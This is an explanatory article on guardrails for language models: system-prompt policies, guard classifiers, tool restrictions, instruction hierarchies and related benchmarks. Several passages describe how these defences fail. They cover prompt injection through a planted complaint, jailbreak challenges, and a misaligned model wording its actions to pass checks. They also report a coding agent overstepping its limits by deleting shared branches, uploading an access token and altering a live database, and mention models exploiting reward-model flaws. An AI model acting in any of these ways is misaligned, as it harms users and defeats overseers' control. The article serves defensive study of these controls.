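# Guardrails and Safety Filters for Language Models: Policy Prompts, Classifiers and Tool Restrictions

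## What guardrails are and where they sit around a model

A guardrail is a check or rule that developers apply around a language model to restrict its inputs, outputs or actions while people are using it. Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service bots run on these models, and most of them have guardrails. A guardrail may be a few sentences of instruction, a smaller model that scores messages for policy violations, or ordinary code that blocks certain actions.

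The word "guardrail" has a narrow sense and a wide one. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) use it only for tools that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and use other names for monitoring, network gateways and access control. Companies that sell models tend to use it for checks on actions too. The wide sense is more useful for describing a whole system, because a single request can pass through all of these controls.

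### One request, start to finish

For example, a company that sells kitchen equipment might run a support assistant that can read customer records, send email and issue refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back.

The company writes a system prompt before the customer types anything. This is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. It describes the assistant's job and rules, such as that it may refund only orders less than thirty days old. When the customer's message arrives, an input check can score it for abuse or attempts to misuse the assistant. If the message passes, the model reads it together with the system prompt.

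The model cannot look up her order itself. It can only write a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments (find the order with this number). A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs the function, and a check can inspect the request before it does. The order record then comes back with any notes staff and customers have typed into it, and a check can screen that text before the model reads it. The model then writes one tool call for the refund and another for a confirmation email. Finally, it writes a reply, which an output check can score before the customer sees it.

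That makes one message, three tool calls, three results and one reply. The customer sees two of these eight items.

Vendors divide up the path in similar ways. Microsoft, in the documentation of its Foundry platform, lists four points at which a check can run: user input, tool call, tool response and output. A detected risk leads either to a label on the content or to a label and a block. The two tool checkpoints exist only for agents (models that act through tools), and Microsoft still marks them as previews. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes five kinds of "rail":

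- Input rails check the user's message before the model runs.
- Retrieval rails filter documents fetched from a knowledge base.
- Dialog rails steer the course of a conversation over several turns.
- Execution rails check tool calls, their arguments and their results.
- Output rails filter, edit or block the reply.

Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA. A kitchen company that installed only those would check the customer's message and the assistant's reply, but not the refund itself.

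A company can have every kind of check and still run them in the wrong places. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail fully overrides the one on the underlying model, so strict settings on the model do nothing if the agent's are lax. When several agents hand work to one another, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that writes the final reply. It advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. A check can either finish before the model starts or run alongside it, which shortens the customer's wait but lets the model start work that the check may then forbid.

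### What each family of guardrail can see and stop

Policy prompts, the plain-language rules in the company's system prompt, apply to everything the model writes, including its tone. But they detect nothing, and nothing outside the model enforces them. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) states that requesting a behaviour in a prompt does not guarantee it. If the model overlooks the thirty-day rule and the company has no other guardrail, the company pays the refund.

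Classifiers run outside the model and check text. An input classifier scores the customer's message without any information about how the model will respond. An output classifier scores the actual reply, but it has to wait for that reply and, as *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes, uses more computation and time. Developers can swap or update either kind without changing the model. Ramnauth and colleagues consider this the main advantage of classifiers. They see the main limit as each classifier's reliance on a fixed list of categories and a finite set of labelled examples. Because classifiers check only text, they can also miss a wrong action behind a harmless sentence, such as "Your refund is on its way" when the money has gone to the wrong person.

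Tool restrictions act on the proposed action. They can check the proposed function, its arguments and the person on whose behalf it would run. They can stop the refund outright, since the harness never runs a call that fails the check, but they don't prevent an insulting reply. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, make the same distinction between controls on what a model says and controls on what a business system executes, and regard the two as complementary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A record lookup would then run freely, while a large refund would wait for a person's approval.

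A tool restriction works only if it sits on the path that an action takes. Toyoda and colleagues list fifteen paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and eight designs for placing a control. A gateway on the network between the agent and its tools can read each request in full, but it misses connections opened by code that the agent runs. A monitor in the operating system's kernel observes nearly everything the agent's processes do but can't read the content, so it can detect that data left the machine but not what the data was. By their analysis, five of the fifteen paths bypass every design except the kernel monitor. That count rests mostly on reasoning about the designs, and their test workload exercised four of the paths. A coding agent that can run any command has many more ways around a control than a support assistant with three fixed functions.

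### Four sources of trouble

The obvious worry is a user who wants content that the model should withhold, such as help with a weapon. An attempt to get that content anyway is called a jailbreak. The text itself is the harm, and it has to appear in the user's input or the model's output, where classifiers can check it.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will later read. For example, someone might file a complaint that includes an order to email the customer list to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant weeks later to summarise recent complaints, the model reads the order along with the rest. A check on the employee's message finds nothing, because the message is harmless and the hostile text came in through a tool result.

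Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safety checks on its coding agent, describes incidents from an internal log. In separate incidents, the agent deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would have approved. It lists honest mistakes separately, such as when an agent assumes a shared resource is its own. Sohail and Haider found a clear case of the honest mistake when they tested an assistant for business software in 25 trials with their safety layers switched off. The model changed the wrong record twice, and the software's own checks allowed it because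 the user had permission to make such a change and the request was correctly formed. The support assistant would make the same error if it refunded the wrong one of two customers named Maria Santos.

The last case is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests every model it releases for this behavior. Guardrails are hard to design for this case because such a model might choose its words and actions to pass the checks.

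Anthropic responds to overeagerness, mistakes, prompt injection and misalignment in the same way, by blocking the action whatever caused it. This is a sound rule for an agent with tools, but it doesn't help when a user wants forbidden text, because there may be no action to block.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

Every guardrail that sorts the harmful from the harmless makes two kinds of error, and each has its own rate:

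- false-block rate = harmless items blocked ÷ all harmless items
- miss rate = harmful items let through ÷ all harmful items

The false-block rate is a share of harmless messages and the miss rate is a share of harmful ones, so when harmful messages are rare, a classifier can have low rates for both and still block mostly harmless messages. Suppose the support assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, 20 of them harmful, and its input classifier has a false-block rate of 2% and a miss rate of 5%. It blocks 19 of the 20 harmful messages and about 200 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten blocked messages are harmless.

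Most classifiers return a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent illustrate this trade-off. A classifier told to give a quick yes-or-no answer and err towards blocking stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. When the same classifier rechecked the actions it had flagged, reasoning before it answered, false blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. The false-block rates come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, but the miss rates come from only 52 overeager ones, so the 17% represents about nine cases and could easily have been several points higher or lower.

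Whether it is worse to block something harmless or to let something harmful through depends on what happens after a block. A developer can tolerate more mistaken blocks when the agent just tries another way than when a block ends the conversation and leaves a customer angry.

### Training on preferences

Guardrails usually surround a model that already declines some requests without being instructed to. It learned to do this in training, largely through preference-based alignment, in which developers collect judgments of which answers are better and train the model to make such answers more likely.

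In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI turned the text predictor GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, using a method that later work built on. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Rankings capture preferences that examples cannot, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities like politeness or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

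The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a second network that assigns each answer a number r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is about 73%, and if A leads by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

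Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model trained to score highly can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws instead of giving better answers.

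*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The method needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but under the same assumptions it aims at the same objective as training that uses them.

Preference training can have a large effect. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the training mostly reflected the preferences of their contractors and of OpenAI's own researchers.

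All of this changes the model's parameters, so the new behaviour stays with the model wherever it is used. A guardrail leaves the parameters unchanged, so a company that removes it has the same model it started with. The customer with the kettle may be unable to tell a refusal, in which the model itself declines, from a block, which a guardrail imposes. The company's engineers need to tell them apart because fixing an unwanted refusal may take another round of training, while an unwanted block may take a one-line edit.

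### Rules that a developer can edit

Two 2023 projects that gave the field much of its vocabulary started from that difference in effort. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced NVIDIA's toolkit, calls the habits a model acquires in training "embedded" rails. Users cannot easily change these at run time, and each new one requires a large set of human ratings. A bank that wants its assistant to avoid politics should not have to gather thousands of ratings first. The toolkit therefore offers "programmable" rails, which the developer writes and which work with models from different suppliers.

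NeMo Guardrails sits between the user and the model and handles each message in three steps. First, a language model restates the message as a short description of what the user wants. The toolkit then looks for a matching conversation flow, which the developer writes in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python. If it finds a match, the flow determines the next step; otherwise, the model proposes one. Finally, the model writes the reply. Rebedea and colleagues call these topical rails. Their other category, execution rails, covered any custom code, including fact-checking and the screening of inputs and outputs. NVIDIA's current documentation uses "execution rails" more narrowly, for checks on tool calls.

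In a test on a mix of harmful and helpful prompts, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful ones on its own and close to 99% with both the input and the output rail in place, though the rails also led it to block 2% of the helpful ones. Each rail was a further call to a well-aligned model, with a yes-or-no question about whether the text was acceptable, so the guardrail relied on the same training it was meant to supplement. Rebedea and colleagues advise against using the toolkit on its own where that can be avoided, especially for safety. The three steps also roughly tripled the cost and delay of each reply.

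Meta followed with Llama Guard in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) found that the tools websites used to moderate posts were a poor fit for conversations with an AI. Each tool enforced one fixed policy, and none distinguished the user's messages from the assistant's, though users mostly ask for information or help and assistants mostly provide it. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Because a safe question can get an unsafe answer, Llama Guard, a language model trained for classification, classifies the two as separate tasks.

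It also receives its list of forbidden categories, with a description of each, as part of the prompt every time it runs. A developer can delete the weapons category or add one on medical advice without retraining, and the change applies from the next message.

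## Policy prompts: telling the model and the classifier the rules

The kitchen company can write its refund rules once and use them in two places. A short version of the policy might read:

1. Refund an order only if it is less than thirty days old.
2. Exception: if the item arrived damaged, refund it up to ninety days after delivery.
3. Condition: if the refund is more than $200, get a staff member's approval first.

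The exception permits something that rule 1 forbids, such as a refund for a kettle that arrived broken forty-five days ago. The condition forbids the assistant from refunding a customer on the spot for a $350 coffee machine she bought last week, even though she is well within rule 1's thirty days.

The company can put these lines in the system prompt, for the main model to follow. It can also put them in the prompt of a guard model, a separate language model that works as a classifier. The guard reads the policy together with a transcript of the conversation and names any rules the assistant has broken. The main model has to apply the policy while it looks up orders and tries to help the customer, whereas the guard only has to judge. Both work from the same sentences, though, so a gap in the policy can mislead both. (Does a customer have to prove that the kettle arrived damaged? Neither model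 can tell from the text above.)

### Whose instructions come first

Other text the model reads can conflict with the system prompt. A customer may ask the assistant to forget the thirty-day limit, or a note in the order record may contain a command. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction to follow when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, who ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. OpenAI has since added a level for application developers between system and user.

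Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down from the most trusted source. Each source i has a set Cᵢ of responses that would satisfy its instructions:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

If the customer asks for a reply in French, the assistant should answer in French, because it can do so and still follow the refund policy. If she wants a refund for an undamaged kettle she bought sixty days ago, the assistant can't satisfy both her and the policy, so it should follow the policy.

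Real messages are harder to sort because nothing marks a piece of text as an instruction or as information. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that an assistant fetches with a tool. The email is only data in one conversation, but in another the same words imply an instruction to share project details, which the system prompt forbids.

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the ranking to OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. Each training task has a high-priority instruction, such as including the word "kiwi" in the answer, and a conflicting message from a less trusted source. A second model writes the conflicting message and revises it if GPT-5-Mini still follows the high-priority instruction. A short program checks whether the answer obeys that instruction. The tasks are easy so that a failure reflects the wrong priority and not a lack of skill. Some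 tasks contain a request that only looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure. Otherwise, the model could score well by refusing everything.

Across 16 tests, the share of responses that followed the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attempts to the model, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one response in eight still failed. In ordinary conversation, however, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

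This kind of training gives the model a strong tendency to follow the ranking, but can't guarantee that it will. The model receives everything as one sequence of text, with markers showing which role each part came from, and the ranking exists only as a learned response to those markers. The ranking is also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn a fixed set of fewer than five levels, and that it is unclear whether they can handle more. The support assistant reads staff notes and customer notes in the same order record, so both get the lowest rank, even though the company trusts its staff more.

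### How often models keep to the system prompt

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions, running each scenario five times. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When text from a tool conflicted with the user's request, they followed the request only 69.6% of the time. The same models passed 96.6% and 98.3%, respectively, of comparable scenarios without a conflict, so the conflict itself caused most of the failures.

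Scores vary very widely between models. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% against conflicting users and 97.2% against conflicting tool results, while the open model Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4% and 5.4%. A good score on one kind of conflict doesn't ensure a good score on the other. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users but 61.2% against tool results.

Models also follow some rules more reliably than others. They stayed within permitted topics and opinions in 93.8% of cases and obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5%, but they obeyed a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2%. A company that wants its assistant to temporarily stop calling tools would do better to disconnect them than to forbid their use.

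Compliance also depends on how a rule is worded. In the 99 scenarios that McCauley and colleagues ran at every level of strictness, compliance rose from 78.3% for a plainly stated rule to 93.2% for one with added clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, but a model then had to give that refusal as well as follow the rule, so the drop may not mean that more models broke the rule.

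Does a stricter prompt improve a model's judgment, or does it only make the model refuse more? In the November 2026 paper *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, by Gupta and Tanwisuth, the answer is mostly the latter. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts and measured two rates: H, the share of unsafe requests that a model refused, and F, the share of safe requests that it refused. From these they calculated two quantities:

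- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model is better at separating unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

Changing the prompt had only a small and inconsistent effect on d′, which depended mainly on the model. The effect on c was larger. Average c fell from 0.553 under prompts that put answering first to 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and c fell for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, which is within the range of the study's prompt averages, that change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. A general safety instruction therefore works much like lowering a classifier's threshold.

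The finding rests mainly on ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download), since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on at most 30 requests. It also concerns broad priorities, such as refusing requests that may enable harm. A refund policy is different because it gives the model facts it could not otherwise have. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about the gain from stricter wording in *IH-Benchmark*. A refusal satisfies many of the rules in that test, so a model could score higher just by refusing more often.

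### Fixed lists of harms and guards that read any policy

Many guard models learn a fixed list of harms in training, such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. Such lists don't cover mistaken refund offers, which can be expensive. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

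Llama Guard reads its categories from the prompt, so a developer could try adding the refund policy as one more category. Hoover and colleagues did this with a later version, Llama Guard 3, on DynaBench, their test of 543 conversations with business-specific policies. Its F1 score was 13.1%. F1 combines the share of flagged conversations that break a rule with the share of rule-breaking conversations that the guard flags, and a perfect guard scores 100%. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3Guard on the same test. The 8-billion-parameter version was given the policy but still judged by its own list of harms. It caught 6 of the 267 violations, with no false alarms.

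A policy-reading guard learns to apply whatever rules the developer supplies. Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard on 40,000 policies assembled from about 5,000 rules. Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on records of agents using tools. Some training examples differ only in the policy, and others only in the agent's actions, so the guard learns that sending a document can be fine for one company and a violation for another.

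Each guard scored higher on the test its own developers built. On DynaBench, the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard judged 80.1% of conversations correctly and AdaGuard 76.8%. On the agent records that Feng and colleagues collected, AdaGuard was right in 89.5% of cases and DynaGuard in 64.1%. Companies should therefore test a guard on their own policies and conversations before relying on published scores.

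OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two free guard models that reason through a supplied policy before giving a label. Developers can read this reasoning to see why the model flagged a message, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. When OpenAI supplied several policies at once, the larger model labelled a text correctly under all of them in 46.3% of cases, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a general-purpose model.

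OpenAI names two drawbacks of a guard that works directly from the policy. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, and its reasoning takes time and computing power. The kitchen company is unlikely to have that many labelled refund conversations, and if it did, the labels would go out of date when the rules changed.

### SafePyramid: finding every broken rule

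*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is the most demanding test of guards that read a policy. It has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including fraud, privacy and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules. The guard has to list exactly the rules that the chatbot broke.

At level L0, the rules are independent. A policy has about 16 rules, and roughly half are distractors that concern the topic of the conversation but don't apply to anything the chatbot did. L1 adds exceptions and conditions like those in the refund policy, and its policies average 29 rules. L2 policies average 33 rules and express the same kinds of rules through an invented framework whose concepts the policy defines, so the guard can't rely on prior knowledge about safety.

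The table gives the share of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules.

| Model and method | L0: separate rules | L1: exceptions and conditions | L2: invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

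Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first because it leads on an average that gives credit for near misses. On exact lists, Claude Opus 4.7 is slightly ahead at L0 and L2. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores probably understate what a company could get from the best models now.

Scoring a guard on the exact list of broken rules is much harsher than scoring its verdict of safe or unsafe. The conversations break about six rules each, and a guard that finds five of the six would rightly call the conversation unsafe but get no credit. Feng and colleagues measured both on their agent records, where GPT-5.2 gave the right overall verdict in 76.1% of cases and the exact list in 52.7%. A score of 12.9% therefore doesn't mean that a guard would let through 87% of bad conversations. The verdict may be enough to decide whether to block a reply. The full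 list matters when the company wants the assistant to correct its reply or needs to explain a decision to a customer.

Small errors add up over a long policy. A guard that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 16 rules right in 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%, close to GPT-5.5's scores at L0 and L1. The length of the policies may therefore account for most of its drop between those levels. With 33 rules, the same guard would score 26%, twice GPT-5.5's score at L2, which suggests that the invented concepts also caused difficulty.

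At L0, models often made mistakes by matching a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. At L1, many mistakes came from applying an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation showed it didn't. A support guard could fail in the same way if a customer wrote that her neighbour's kettle had arrived damaged.

The smaller guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, raised its L1 score from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time, with the related parts of the policy already arranged for it. This takes a separate call to the guard for every rule. A company can get part of the benefit without the extra calls by writing each exception into the rule it modifies.

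Language models wrote the conversations and policies in SafePyramid and did most of the checking. Human experts reviewed a sample and agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time. Nobody has measured how well people do at the task, and they might make many mistakes too with lists this long.

### Telling an agent how powerful its tools are

A prompt can also describe the tools. Suppose the support assistant has one tool that issues a refund through the normal process and another that edits the payment database directly. Both would get the customer her money, but a mistake with the database tool could do far more damage. The assistant should therefore use the refund tool, following the rule security engineers call least privilege, which is to use no more authority than the task needs.

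In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether agents choose overly powerful tools less often when each tool's description states its level of authority. They ran eight models through 544 scenarios, each with three standard tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task. The first call to a standard tool always failed with a temporary error and a second call succeeded, so an agent never needed a powerful tool.

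The researchers added a label to each description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Separately, they tried an instruction to follow least privilege and to retry or use similar tools after an error. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that gained most, were:

| What the agent saw | Used a powerful tool before trying all standard ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
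|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly changed the order in which the agent tried its tools. In one scenario, the agent without labels switched to a powerful tool after one error. With labels, it tried all three standard tools and hit three errors before using the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool successfully.

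Parkinson and colleagues also tried labels giving each tool's typical response time, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect. These labels did not significantly reduce premature use of powerful tools in any model, and in two models they significantly increased it. On two smaller models, the privilege labels kept most of their effect even after the researchers replaced 30% of the privilege values with random numbers.

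Adding labels to the instruction did not help every model. GPT-5.2 finished 68.9% of scenarios safely with the instruction alone and 65.8% with the instruction and labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool in any condition, but it often stopped and reported the errors without retrying, so it completed few tasks. Five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of scenarios safely, even in the best condition. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an easy addition to outside enforcement, not a replacement for it. The benchmark's creators had instead proposed training the model further, which takes more work than editing a description.

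### Which rules a prompt can carry

A policy prompt is easy to change and can state the company's specific rules exactly. If just before Christmas the company extends its refund period to sixty days, someone changes one number and the new rule applies from the next conversation. The prompt can also cover things that are hard to program, such as staying polite to an angry customer or recognising that "it came in two pieces" means the item arrived damaged.

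Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, propose splitting the rules by how serious the harm is. They train a model to apply fixed rules to the gravest harms, such as violent extremism, and leave the rest to a policy in the prompt. The model checks the fixed rules first, then the policy, which can tell it to comply with, redirect or reject a type of request. In their tests on public benchmarks, about 4% of responses were still unsafe, so even rules trained into the model sometimes fail, although Si and colleagues describe the fixed rules as impossible to override.

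A prompt cannot stop a refund that the model has wrongly decided to make. A guard with the same policy may catch the mistake, but it is also a language model and will miss some violations. The company can enforce the thirty-day limit more reliably with a few lines of code that check the order's age in its database before the refund runs. Politeness can't be checked this way, so the company has to rely on a written rule and a model's interpretation of it.

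## Input and output classifiers: how they are trained and how they err

A guard that is given its policy each time it runs suits refund rules, which a company may change often. Rules against helping someone make a chemical weapon change far less often, and a mistake in applying them could do much more harm. For harms like these, a developer can train a classifier on thousands of examples so that it learns the policy in advance.

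### From a written list to a block

The developer starts by describing what to forbid and what to allow. A heading such as "weapons" isn't enough, because novelists, historians and lawmakers also ask about weapons.

Next, the developer collects examples and labels each one harmful or harmless. The developer then trains an existing language model further on these examples, a step called fine-tuning, until its classifications mostly match the labels. Because the model can already process language, it only has to learn what the policy counts as harmful.

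The finished classifier gives each new message a score between 0 and 1. There are two common ways to get this score. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer can train it to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. Alternatively, the developer can add a small layer that turns the model's internal state into a number z, and convert that number with the sigmoid function, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula for preferences:

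score = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The system blocks the message if the score is above the threshold.

### Where the examples come from

Meta trained Llama Guard, its 2023 classifier, on examples labelled by its in-house red team. Inan and colleagues defined six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. They took opening messages from conversations Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research and had a Llama model write the replies, some helpful and some refusing. The red team labelled 13,997 pairs of messages and replies, and the researchers used a quarter of them for testing. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 messages on criminal planning but only 89 on suicide and self-harm.

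Inan and colleagues also trained Llama Guard to use only the categories listed in its prompt. In some training examples, they removed the violated category from the prompt and changed the label to "safe". A request for an illegal gun was therefore labeled unsafe only when the prompt listed guns.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced most of the hand labelling with generated text. They began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is permitted and forbidden. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. A language model not trained to refuse writes questions and answers for every part of the constitution, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Other programs paraphrase the examples, translate them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also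 add harmless questions written by contractors.

Each training example takes its label from the rule used to generate it, so nobody has to label it by hand. When a new threat appears, the developers can add a rule, generate examples and retrain. This takes longer than editing Llama Guard's prompt, but it trains the classifier on many examples of the new rule.

Generated examples can, however, train a classifier to rely on keywords. If nearly every training message containing the word "malware" is harmful, a classifier can do well in training by detecting the word. It will then block requests from people whose job is to remove malware. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input classifier that the company Astroware AI designed to address this problem. For every harmful subcategory in its constitution, Astroware generated harmless requests on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary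 but a different purpose. For example, a request for help with arson and a question from a fire investigator may both mention an accelerant. Because the word appears in both harmful and harmless examples, the classifier has to learn the difference in purpose.

The constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and the training and test data contain about 1.26 million messages. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden topic, and 17% are ordinary. The two harmless groups address different kinds of false block. If a customer of the kitchen company asks which knife is best for cutting up a carcass, the classifier might block the question because it resembles one about violence. It might also block a complaint about a late delivery because the capital letters look hostile, though the subject is unrelated to any forbidden topic. More examples about knives would help with the first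 message but not the second.

On seven English benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had a false-block rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. Its average F1 score of 90.9% was higher than that of any other open guard in the comparison, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Astroware then reviewed 1,420 of its classifiers' apparent errors and concluded that about half were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. One benchmark, for example, had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Wrong labels accounted for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false blocks. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. However, Astroware judged the labels by its own constitution, so some of these "mistakes" may only reflect a benchmark's stricter policy.

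### How the first Constitutional Classifiers performed

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and the best-known results come from different ones. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a lower bound of just over 3,000. Nobody got answers to all ten questions that had even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers.

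The second system used smaller classifiers, a larger set of harmless examples and new thresholds. On a large set of generated jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this rise was not statistically significant.

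That version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider constitution, the false-block rate on production traffic was about 1.74%. A company that adds topics to a classifier should therefore expect more false blocks.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one team found a universal jailbreak. Participants could check whether an answer was detailed enough with an automatic grader, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the earlier result had shown only that one group of people failed to find a universal jailbreak in one system.

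These figures are now largely out of date. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a successor built from probes and a cascade refused 0.05% of harmless queries and added about 1% to computing costs.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chat assistants usually display an answer as they generate it. If the output classifier waits for the full answer, the assistant must either hold back the text until the check is done or risk showing the user harmful content.

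The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built gives a new score after every token. The score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, based on the part written so far. In training, the classifier sees an answer of T tokens, t₁ to t_T, with a label y that is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = λ · L_text + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_k)), summed over k from 1 to T

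BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong verdict. Summing it over every k trains the classifier to reach the right verdict as early as it can. The first term trains the classifier to keep predicting text well, and λ sets that term's weight.

The system permanently stops the answer the first time a score exceeds the threshold, so a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 chances to set off a false block. To account for this, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each token's score during training with the highest score so far, so that even a single spike in a harmless answer was penalized heavily.

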